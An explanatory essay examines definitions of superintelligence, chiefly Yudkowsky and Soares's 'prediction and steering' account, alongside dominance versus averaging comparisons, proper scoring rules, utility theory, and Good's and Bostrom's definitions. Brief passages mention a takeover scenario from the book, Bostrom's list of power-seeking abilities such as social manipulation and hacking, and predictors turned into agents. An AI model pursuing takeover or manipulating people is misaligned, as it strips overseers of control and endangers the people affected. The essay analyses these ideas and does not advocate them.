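# Defining superintelligence as surpassing humans at all prediction and steering

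## What the definition claims and what it has to settle

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intelligence far beyond any human's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, define it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) in terms of predicting the world and steering it. They call a mind a superintelligence if it far outdoes every human at nearly all problems of both kinds, at least where human performance leaves substantial room for improvement.

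Prediction means assigning probabilities to what one will observe. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow has made a prediction, and we can score it once we know the weather. Steering means choosing actions that bring about outcomes the agent ranks highly. A driver steers by picking a route to a shop, going round a closed road and arriving there. The same journey would be poor steering if the driver had wanted to go to the railway station. Most activities involve both; the driver, for example, also has to predict whether the lorry ahead will pull out.

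### Tasks, domains and the people in the comparison

A task is a situation together with a rule for scoring performance in it. One example is giving a probability of rain in Lisbon for each of the next hundred days, with a score that depends on which days turn out wet. Changing the scoring rule changes the task, so a driver who tries to save time and a driver who tries to save fuel perform different tasks on the same road. A domain is a class of related tasks, such as chess or weather forecasting.

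The human baseline is the people, tools and time that a system is compared against. A meteorologist with satellite images and a week to think is much harder to beat than the same meteorologist looking out of a window. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that better technology keeps raising what people can do, so the baseline rises too. At the extreme, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. A usable baseline therefore has to specify which tools people may use.

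It is also unclear whom the system has to beat. In the book's introduction, quoted in Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task". Suppose there are a thousand tasks and a thousand specialists, and each specialist beats the system at only one task, a different one in each case. The system then exceeds every specialist at 999 of the thousand tasks, even though some specialist beats it at each task. On a stronger reading, the system must beat the best person at each of nearly all the tasks, such as the world champion at chess and the best forecaster alive at forecasting. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to intend the stronger reading. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, they assume that neither individuals nor real-world groups of people could compete with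 a superintelligence in any practically important domain.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI roughly equal to a human across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues define it as matching the median human on most of these tasks. They say the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because current models are. They reserve "superintelligence" for AI that is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. This excludes DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which surpassed people at the board game Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the term AGI because "human-level" could reasonably mean several things. Older definitions of superintelligence, from I. J. Good's in 1965 to Nick Bostrom's in 2014, also compare a machine with humans, but their wording of how broad the comparison is differs.

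### Every task, most tasks and the average

"Better than humans at everything", "better at most things" and "better on average" sound like stronger and weaker versions of one claim. They are different kinds of comparison, and they can disagree about which of two systems is ahead. Take two imaginary systems and three tasks, each with a score out of 100:

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
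| Forecasting rain | 90 | 70 |
| Driving to a shop | 85 | 75 |
| Negotiating a rent | 20 | 80 |

System A dominates system B on a set of tasks T if A does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In symbols, s_A(t) ≥ s_B(t) for every task t in T, with strict inequality for at least one, where s_A(t) is A's score on t. Neither system in the table dominates the other, because A scores higher on two of the three tasks but B has the higher average, 75 to 65.

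The majority verdict depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If "negotiating a rent" is split into negotiating a rent, a salary and the price of a car, and B wins all three, B leads by three tasks to two although neither system has changed. The average depends on how the tasks are weighted. If forecasting and driving count equally, B leads only while negotiation carries more than a fifth of the total weight, and A leads below that. The average also depends on how each skill is scored, since a stricter examiner who halves every score for one skill changes the totals without changing which system is better at each skill.

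Dominance requires only that we can tell who did better on each task. We don't have to weigh performance on one task against performance on another, and rescoring a task doesn't change the result if it preserves the order of the scores. The result can depend on how we divide up the tasks, however. A chess program that wins every match may still misplay one rare type of position, and if that type of position counts as a separate task, the program is not dominant.

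This answers one well-known objection, at least in its bluntest form. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argues on his blog The Technium that because intelligence is not a single dimension, "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, finds Kelly's case unconvincing, and on this point it seems right. We can call one box bigger than another if it is longer, wider and deeper, without needing a single measure of size. Yudkowsky and Soares accept Kelly's premise in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, also on the companion site, but they observe that humans far surpass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not one quantity either.

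Kelly's point still holds for boxes that are longer but narrower, and most real comparisons are of that sort. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and to make odd errors even within areas where it excels. They argue that reducing such a profile to one number would require sorting all cognitive work into types, weighting each type, measuring the system on every type and combining the results. Such a model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there would always be another model, about as plausible, with a very different answer. This argument counts against averaging, but it doesn't apply to true dominance, where every set of positive weights gives the same winner once the scores are fixed.

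The definition differs from strict dominance, however, because it requires a system to be "much" more capable than humans on "almost every" problem. Since "almost every" permits exceptions, applying the definition requires deciding how many are too many and whether important exceptions count for more than trivial ones. Strict dominance avoids this counting and weighting. "Much" also requires a measure of how far the system's ability exceeds that of humans, since a ranking can show that a system beats the best human forecaster but not by how much.

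The companion site uses "superhuman AI" for a weaker condition, in which AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals but top humans may still win at a few tasks. "Superintelligent AI" vastly outstrips people. The authors use the two terms interchangeably through most of the book. This does little harm to their argument about danger, since they think the weaker kind could already be lethal, but it means the same word can refer to either standard.

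### Four things "coherent" can mean

Someone who asks whether the definition is coherent may want to know whether anything can satisfy it, whether it makes clear what counts, whether it ranks systems that fall short, or whether prediction and steering can be measured in the same unit. A definition can do well on some of these questions and badly on others.

A definition can be clear and still describe nothing, as "the largest prime number" does. A definition of superintelligence that required success at everything would have this problem, since, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, no finite entity could achieve every goal in every environment. Surpassing humans is a weaker requirement, because humans are also helpless in most of the universe. At the centre of a star, for example, neither humans nor a machine would succeed. Tasks that people already do perfectly are harder cases, because no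 machine can do better. The clause about room for improvement is meant to exclude them.

A definition that something could satisfy may still be too vague to apply. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their wording as very rough and good enough for their book. They also argue, in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, that nobody needs a precise definition of intelligence to build it, just as people made fire long before they had a theory of it. That seems right, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide whether a particular system falls under a ban, or to a company that has promised to stop short of building superintelligence.

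The human side of the comparison may be vague as well. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that "human-level" generality is ill-defined because human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities shaped by evolution and circumstance. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to important tasks instead, whether or not humans can do them. This measure doesn't use humans as the yardstick, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

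A definition built on near-dominance may identify superintelligence well enough without ranking two systems that both fall short of it. Scoring a decathlon involves a similar difficulty. An athlete who beat every rival in all ten events would be the best decathlete under any scoring system. But to rank athletes with mixed results, officials need a table that converts seconds and metres into points, and a different table could produce a different champion.

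People nonetheless talk as if there were such a verdict when they call one model closer to superintelligence than another or draw intelligence as a rising curve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that such a curve needs a linear ordering of intelligence on its vertical axis. The comparison with chimpanzees correctly shows that a large enough gap is obvious without a scale, but it doesn't supply that ordering or help compare two systems of roughly similar standing and different strengths.

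The remaining issue is whether prediction and steering can be measured in the same unit. A rain forecast can be scored against the weather, whatever the forecaster hoped for, but a drive can be scored only once someone specifies where the driver wanted to go. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this contrast in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, where they call the choice of destination a free parameter that prediction lacks. So even if each skill has a good measure, nothing guarantees that a gain in one is equivalent to any particular gain in the other.

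In practice, a system can also be good at prediction without being able to steer. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, argues that the book collapses understanding and acting into one concept, and offers Google Maps as a counterexample because it predicts commute times but cannot drive a car. The reviewer's larger complaint is that including steering in the definition assumes, without argument, that every intelligent system is a world-shaping agent. The Google Maps example does little damage to the definition's coherence, because a superintelligence has to excel at both prediction and steering, so a superb predictor that steered badly would not qualify. But the example does make it harder to give a system an overall score. If one person improved the forecasts of Google Maps and another taught a mediocre forecaster to drive, it would not be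 obvious which system had gained more intelligence.

These four questions are the test for each of the nine cases that follow, which include definitions, measures and working AI systems. The questions have become practical because AI systems now prove theorems that had been unsolved for generations. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old problem about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) covered the announcement before outside experts had checked the proof. A day after the proof's release, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Systems of the same generation still perform unevenly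 on ordinary research work, so how close any of them is to superintelligence depends on how one ranks a mixed record.

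## Yudkowsky and Soares: intelligence as prediction and steering

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines superintelligence twice. The introduction briefly defines it as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. After explaining what they mean by intelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares define it more carefully as a mind that is "much more capable than any human" at predicting and steering, in "almost every" kind of problem that calls for either. They limit the comparison to problems where people's performance leaves room for substantial improvement. *Book Review*, a sympathetic summary of the book on the forum LessWrong, quotes the whole passage.

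The restriction exempts tasks with little headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful adult never loses. The introduction's version has no such exemption, so its "almost" has to cover every such task. In the careful version, "almost" allows a few exceptions among the problems with plenty of headroom.

The book is less clear about which humans a superintelligence must surpass. The definition mentions "any human", while the introduction also describes AI that is smarter than humanity collectively. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical review on LessWrong, objects that the book treats the two as interchangeable. They are different standards, since a machine might design aircraft better than any engineer alive and still lose to a company that employs ten thousand of them. A claim that AI surpasses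 humanity collectively also needs to specify when, because, as the review adds, the humanity a superintelligence would actually face will have defences built with earlier AI and will be harder to beat than the humanity of 2025.

### A definition by function

On the companion site If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as anything that does the work of predicting and steering. They compare this to defining an engine. A physicist might point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, then describe an engine generally as anything that converts non-mechanical energy into motion. The description has to be about what engines do, because the insides of a rocket and the muscles of a hamster have almost nothing in common.

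Their two examples, the stock market and the chess program Stockfish, are deliberately unlike a brain. The stock market predicts in one narrow domain. Today's price of a Microsoft share is a good guide to tomorrow's, because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. Stockfish steers in another, by choosing moves that lead to checkmate whatever the opponent tries. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also on the companion site, the authors point out that a person playing Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. An observer can therefore recognise skilled steering from its results without understanding the method.

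This approach lets us compare a machine with a person without first deciding whether the machine understands anything or is conscious. But while engineers can state the power of both a rocket and a hamster in watts, Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as involving two kinds of work, prediction and steering, and offer a ready-made measure only for prediction.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster learns to exaggerate if it is trained in the obvious way, with a reward equal to the probability it gave to whatever happened. This is true even if its probabilities must add up to 100 percent, a rule that stops it from claiming any reward it likes by giving every possibility a gigantic number. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who answers 100 percent earns 1 eight times in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.8. A forecaster who honestly answers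 80 percent, leaving 20 percent for the alternative, earns 0.8 eight times in ten and 0.2 twice in ten, an average of 0.68. The companion site gives this second average as 0.64, which leaves out the 0.04 contributed by the times the event doesn't happen, but the conclusion is the same. In general, a forecaster who reports a probability of p earns an average of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p, which is highest when p is 1.

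A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really believe. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, has this property. For the 80 percent event, a report of p has an expected log score of

0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is 0.8/p − 0.2/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.8. A forecaster who honestly reports 80 percent averages −0.50, one who reports 90 percent averages −0.54, and one who reports 99 percent averages −0.93. A forecaster who reports 100 percent averages minus infinity, because the event sometimes doesn't happen and the score is then the logarithm of zero.

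Other rules are also proper. Yudkowsky acknowledges that squared error rewards honesty too in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, the essay that the companion site cites for the mathematics. Under that rule, a forecaster who gives probability p to an event that happens receives a penalty of (1 − p)², and the expected penalty for the 80 percent event is again lowest at p = 0.8. To choose between the two rules, Yudkowsky adds the requirement that the total score be the same however the examiner divides up the questions.

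His example is a light that flashes red, green or blue. A forecaster gives green a 60 percent chance on the first flash and, after seeing green, gives blue a 25 percent chance on the second. The forecaster's probability for green then blue is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 percent. An examiner could score the two forecasts separately and add the results, or score the sequence as a single forecast. If the score depends only on the probability given to what happened, the two methods always agree only if Score(ab) = Score(a) + Score(b) for any probabilities a and b. Among reasonable functions, only logarithms satisfy this. With base-2 logarithms, which give scores in bits, the separate scores are −0.74 and −2, and the score for the sequence is −2.74.

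### Two forecasters in opposite orders

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this mathematics that there is, roughly speaking, "only one really good way" to evaluate a prediction. We can test this claim with two forecasters who each predict the same two events, both of which happen.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the first event | 0.30 | 0.99 | B |
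| Probability given to the second event | 0.10 | 0.02 | A |
| Total log score (higher is better) | −3.51 | −3.92 | A |
| Total squared error (lower is better) | 1.30 | 0.96 | B |
| Squared error, both events as one question | 1.42 | 1.90 | A |

The log score puts A ahead and squared error puts B ahead, although both rules are proper. The last row shows the weakness that Yudkowsky's requirement is meant to remove. An examiner can replace the two yes-or-no questions with one question that has four answers (both events, only the first, only the second, neither). If each forecaster treats the events as independent, squared error summed over the four answers favours A, even though neither forecaster's beliefs have changed. The log scores stay the same. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows the same reversal with forecasts of rain in New York and Tokyo.

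*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that when events are independent, adding up log scores ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to all the actual outcomes occurring together. That probability is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent, for A and just under 2 percent for B.

Other arguments also favor the log score. When a question has three or more possible answers, it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the true answer. McCutcheon illustrates why this matters with a coin toss, followed by a die roll only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a 70 percent chance but disagree about how likely the die is to land on six. The coin lands heads. Squared error gives Amy a penalty of 0.14 and Beatrice 0.135, so it ranks them by their forecasts for a roll that never happened. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly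 Proper Scoring Rules*, adds that forecasters keep the same relative standing under the log score after a smooth change of variable. For example, converting wind speed forecasts into wind power does not affect their standing, but it can change their order under the rival rules Du considers. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the log score is also the only strictly proper rule that fits the way evidence accumulates by multiplication.

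All this makes a good case for the log score as a default, but it doesn't show that A is the better forecaster, because a forecast's usefulness depends on the decision someone uses it to make. Suppose a shopkeeper can put up a flood barrier that costs a fraction c of the damage a flood would do. Putting it up is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is greater than c, so c is the shopkeeper's threshold for acting. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the general result that any sufficiently regular proper score for yes-or-no questions adds up the avoidable losses of people with every threshold between 0 and 1, and that the scores differ only in how much weight they give each threshold. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. The log score uses a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1.

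Suppose both events in the table are floods. A shopkeeper whose barrier costs half the damage would put it up before the first flood on B's forecast of 0.99 but not on A's forecast of 0.30, so she does better with B's forecasts. If the barrier costs a twentieth of the damage, she would put it up before the first flood on either forecast but before the second only on A's, so she does better with A's. B's forecasts are better at cost thresholds from 0.30 to 0.99, as a share of the damage, and A's are better from 0.02 to 0.10. Squared error favours B because B's range is wider, while the log score favours A because it gives heavy weight to thresholds close to zero, where A's range lies.

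*Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, for which the score measures the harm done by acting on the forecast. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing whose decisions count and how much. Yudkowsky and Soares place the free parameter entirely in steering, but prediction has a smaller one when we rank forecasters who are good at different things.

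Forecasters choose a score according to their purpose. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends matching the score to the task.

When the true chance of an earthquake is 0.001, for example, forecasts of zero and 0.002 have the same expected squared error, but the log score makes the forecast of zero infinitely worse. That severity suits a city that must never rule out a disaster. The economist Reinhard Selten complained that the log score makes it an "unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely unlikely that then happens. McCutcheon finds the infinite penalty reasonable, because someone who gives zero probability to a real event would in theory take and lose any number of bets against it. The penalty is finite for any forecast above zero, and is only about 40 bits for a one-in-a-trillion forecast when the event occurs.

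The log score also doesn't determine which questions to ask. If we add a third event like the first, with the same forecasts, B leads, −3.93 to −4.71. A log total depends on which events we choose, though not on how we group them, so the problem of weighting tasks remains.

How much the choice of scoring rule matters depends on how close the forecasters are. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear criterion for preferring one proper rule to another, but also cites a comparison of British inflation forecasts in which three rules ranked the forecasters similarly. All proper rules give the best expected score to someone who reports the true probabilities, so, as Du notes, they can disagree only when no forecaster is perfect. This is enough to support Yudkowsky and Soares's main point, that minds with the same information will tend towards the same predictions as they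 improve. The choice of rule also wouldn't matter if a machine's lead were so large that its forecasts served people better at every threshold, because it would then win under every proper rule. If the lead were smaller or patchier, the choice could decide who is ahead.

### Steering and the choice of goal

For steering, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem from the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent choosing between gambles with known probabilities, and it assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

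- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- The preferences never run in a circle.
- If one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses the agent's preference between them.

Given these assumptions, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ.

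Suppose two drivers can each take the motorway or a back road. The motorway takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and an hour otherwise, an average of 24 minutes. The back road always takes 30. The first driver wants the shortest average trip, so she should take the motorway. The second will miss a train if the trip takes more than 30 minutes, so he should take the back road. They agree about the traffic and differ only in their utility functions. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either function, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call the utility function a completely free parameter.

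Their rough statement of the theorem is that anything pursuing some outcomes over others either behaves inefficiently or is well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. Behaving inefficiently means, roughly, spending resources for nothing or passing up free ones. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit. The theorem goes further than von Neumann and Morgenstern, who took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived beliefs and utilities together, from stronger assumptions.

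The companion site gives the example of Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides that they were sour. Suppose a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing, and the fox refuses. If he wanted the grapes, he should have paid, and if he didn't, he should not have wasted energy jumping. The fox has let his failure at steering distort his prediction about the taste. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that effective minds do two distinguishable kinds of work, one like believing and one like satisfying preferences. They have to add that the utility function must be simple and constant over time, because a function that changed as soon as the fox gave up could make sense of anything he did.

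The theorem supports the distinction between beliefs and goals, but it doesn't measure skill at steering. A beginner at chess can have consistent preferences about winning and still lose every game to Stockfish, because the beginner fails to find the good moves. The theorem also doesn't provide a unit for measuring steering. We can multiply all of an agent's utilities by ten, or add a hundred to each, without changing any of its choices, so the size of a utility gain means nothing on its own. Yudkowsky's separate measure of steering, optimisation power, avoids this problem by using only the order in which an agent ranks outcomes.

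To compare two agents at steering, we have to give them the same destination, which is possible in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an instructor can teach someone to drive wherever the learner hopes to go, and that opposing generals can be equally skilled while trying to bring about opposite results. But there are as many steering problems as there are goals, so "almost every" steering problem means little until someone decides which goals to count.

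### Why a good predictor has to steer

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish prediction from steering in theory, but they don't expect a working AI to have separate parts for each. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires a new theory, which may require an experiment. A physicist who finds while building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets has to change the plan, which is steering. Deciding what to think about next is also steering, because it involves choosing a means to an end.

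*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a simple model to show how the two become entangled. An expert must report the bias of a coin and can flip it as often as desired, at a small cost per flip. Every strictly proper scoring rule makes the expert's final report honest, but the rule also affects how many flips the expert thinks worthwhile, and so how accurate the report will be. Rules designed to prevent large errors give the expert little reason to distinguish 98 percent from 99 percent, and more reason to distinguish 50 percent from 51. The log score comes within about three percent of the best possible value on the work's index of expected error, whether errors count by their size, their square or their fourth power, and it beats the squared-error rule each time. It is therefore a good incentive for gathering evidence, though not the best one in any of these cases.

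Reason's reviewer rejects the conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares draw from experiments, arguing that the need for experiments shows only that systems that can't act will miss some predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would forecast better than one that couldn't, but it still wouldn't control the weather. The reviewer is right about the weather, since handling instruments is a different task from moving a storm. But the example doesn't support the idea of a superintelligence that only predicts, because a system that outdid people at almost every prediction problem would need to be good at designing and running experiments in many fields.

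*IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* raises a better doubt. Its author expects AI's predictive abilities to grow a great deal without much growth in any desire to do something other than predict. The post originally referred to "steering abilities" rather than desire. The author changed the wording after a commenter pointed out that a predictor easily becomes an agent if someone asks it which action would best bring about a result and then carries out that action. The exchange exposes an ambiguity in the definition, which is about what a mind can do. A superb predictor that never acts on its own might fail the steering half but pass it once someone adds a few lines of code. Whether it counts as a superintelligence depends on whether we assess it alone or together with whatever people can easily attach to it.

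### What the authors concede

The book calls an intelligence more general when it can predict and steer across a broader range of domains. By this standard humans are more general than octopuses, even if an octopus is better at controlling eight arms. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and that they can't quantify "challenges and environments" in a way that would turn their description into such a theory. They think they are further from defining generality than from defining intelligence.

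Yudkowsky and Soares can still rank some systems by generality. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't even play draughts. The methods behind AlphaGo could also be used to learn chess and Atari video games, so they were more general, though they couldn't fetch milk from a shop. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend judging generality by how much a system can learn. They compare two newcomers to a town: Alice, who memorises the routes she needs, and Beth, who studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual journeys, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited.

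This advice fits awkwardly with the definition of superintelligence, which doesn't mention learning. A system that had memorised a good answer to almost every problem would satisfy it as well as one that worked the answers out. The difference matters less in practice, because new problems keep appearing and the memorised answers would soon fail to cover them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also rank systems that fall far short of superintelligence, relying on an overall impression where their definition gives no ranking. In a comparison that is now dated, they judged that o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, knew more than any single human but was "shallow" next to a twelve-year-old. They admitted that it was becoming hard to say exactly what the model lacked.

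The companion site's "very rough definitions" leave a similar gap between superhuman AI and superintelligence. Superhuman AI must beat the most competent humans in "a fair comparison across a wide range of tricky tasks", but Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to choose the tasks or what makes a comparison fair. They use this weaker category mainly because they need it for the second part of the book, where an AI that starts out only slightly smarter than people takes over.

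### Is the definition empty or rigged?

The definition of intelligence as prediction and steering is substantive, because most computers don't meet it. Deep Blue could steer only a chessboard, and nothing in the words "prediction" and "steering" guarantees that any machine will ever run a military campaign or discover a drug better than people can. This answers a sceptic who might call "computers will be intelligent" a tautology because prediction and steering are just the sorts of things that computers do.

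The charge is stronger against the definition as an explanation. Saying that a machine solves problems because it is intelligent, and that it is intelligent because it predicts and steers well, doesn't explain how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they describe "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that nobody yet understands well, and they apply it to capabilities instead of the processes behind them. *Advanced agent properties*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, says more bluntly that if a machine is building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a star, it hardly matters whether anyone calls it intelligent. This is a fair answer for someone worried about effects, but it gives no reason to expect such a machine, which Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue for separately.

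*Book Review* questions whether steering describes people very well. Its author thinks that people mostly follow habits and let events take their course, only occasionally adjusting the habits towards some end, and that this is the sensible way for a mind with limited time and memory to operate. A definition by function can accommodate this, because a habit that reliably gets a commuter to work steers the car whether or not the commuter is thinking about the route. But the observation does change the human baseline. People acting out of habit are easier to beat than people who are concentrating, so a comparison with humans should specify how hard the humans are trying.

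Reason's reviewer makes the more serious accusation that including steering rigs the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people may define intelligence differently in other contexts, since "words are just words", and that readers of the book should think of artificial prediction and steering. That is enough to defend the definition, because defining superintelligence as both prediction and steering doesn't cause a machine that can do both to exist.

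Yudkowsky and Soares don't infer from the definition alone that a superintelligence must have goals of its own, so the accusation fails. As *Book Review* summarises it, the book argues separately that training a system to succeed at tasks also trains it to pursue success tenaciously, because "wanting is an effective strategy for doing". A critic can accept the definition and reject that argument, for instance by holding that a system might steer very well towards its users' goals without having any of its own. Reason's reviewer also points to markets, which predict and steer and have made people richer without destroying them. Markets don't meet the definition of superintelligence, because they outdo individuals in only a few domains and can't attempt most of the others, but they show that something can predict and steer well and still be useful.

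## Good, Bostrom and the Statement on Superintelligence: how each words "all"

A definition that compares machines with people has to specify which tasks count, which people the machine must beat, and by how much. Yudkowsky and Soares require the machine to be "much more capable" than "any human" at "almost every" prediction and steering problem. Sixty years earlier, the statistician I. J. Good set a stricter standard in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

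### Good: every activity of every person

Beating every person and beating the best person at each activity are different standards only when a definition allows exceptions, as "almost all" does. For example, a system could beat each of a thousand specialists at 999 tasks but lose to each at their own specialty. It would surpass every specialist at almost all tasks, but it would fail Good's test, which requires surpassing them at all tasks.

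Good's definition is clear, but it also means that a single exception disqualifies a machine. Good expected his machine to translate languages and perhaps to write fine prose and poetry at high speed. If it beat everyone at everything except writing limericks, it would not be ultraintelligent.

Good's definition compares the machine with one person working alone. Good thought that people working closely with computers might produce the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine existed, but his definition doesn't require the machine to surpass those partnerships or a team of people.

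Good never put a number on how "far" the machine must surpass people, though he did give figures for its cost and value. He thought that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. So either he thought the gap was small or he expected ability to rise steeply with spending. He also suggested, not entirely seriously, that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the £100 billion at which another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes. He was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

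Good's most famous argument depends only on a machine's skill at designing machines, though his definition covers every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be far better at it than any person. It could therefore design even better machines, and Good thought the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. If Good is right, a machine that was superb at designing machines but hopeless at poetry, diplomacy and law would set off the same explosion.

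Whether he is right depends on conditions that "all" doesn't guarantee. A large team would presumably build the first machine, and a machine that outdoes each member may still be unable to improve on what they made together. Further improvements also must not become too hard. If each generation of machines works twice as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes ten times as much work, each generation takes five times as long to arrive as the one before, and progress slows down.

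One could partly defend the broad definition by arguing that designing machines draws on many other abilities, though this argument supports including only the abilities that help with design. Good thought his machine would have to be very good at ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. A designer today would also need physics, and might have to persuade someone to pay for a factory.

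Good claims that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. Breadth matters more for this claim, because the machine or its descendants must be able to invent everything else people want. Even then, the machine that starts the intelligence explosion could lack that breadth, and only its descendants at the end might have it.

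### Bostrom: who decides what is of interest

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows the exceptions that Good ruled out. "Of interest" excludes domains that nobody cares about, so a machine doesn't have to be good at guessing which of two raindrops will reach the bottom of a window first.

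Bostrom doesn't specify whose interest counts, and a drug company, a poet and a defence ministry would list different domains. His own concern is whether a machine could gain power over the world. Later in the book he picks out six abilities that matter for this: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and producing wealth. An examiner could design tests if those are the domains of interest, but if the phrase covers whatever interests anyone, the list is endless. "Of interest" therefore works as a crude set of weights, in which some domains count fully and others don't count at all, and someone still has to choose the weights.

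Bostrom's first definition compares superintelligence with "humans", but in the next chapter he compares it with the best current human minds. He also changes the breadth from virtually all cognitive domains to "many very general cognitive domains", which is a weaker requirement. He admits that this is still vague, and distinguishes three forms of superintelligence that could fit it.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A machine that thinks exactly like a good mathematician, but ten thousand times as fast, does a year of the mathematician's thinking in about 53 minutes. If both have an hour to work on a problem, the machine does far better, but if the mathematician has a year and the machine has an hour, they do about equally well. Whether the machine "greatly exceeds" human performance therefore depends on how much time the test allows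 each side. In war or business both sides usually have the same amount of time, so Bostrom has good reason to count speed, but a test would have to state its time limits.

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Companies and scientific communities are cognitive systems in this sense, so his standard is much higher than Good's, which is a lone thinker. Bostrom fixes the baseline at the early twenty-first century, so it doesn't rise as human organisations improve. He remarks that present-day humanity might already come close to qualifying by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people lived in small bands.

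The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing people with other animals, since an elephant couldn't do algebra even with more time or the help of more elephants. Neither speed nor the number of minds would measure this advantage, and the comparison doesn't provide another way to measure it.

These forms would do best at different tasks. A collective is good at work that can be divided into parts, such as designing an aircraft, and may gain little on a problem that needs one person's insight. Bostrom thinks the differences matter less in the long run, because each form could eventually create the others. That argument also depends mainly on the ability to design machines.

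### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The statement has gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

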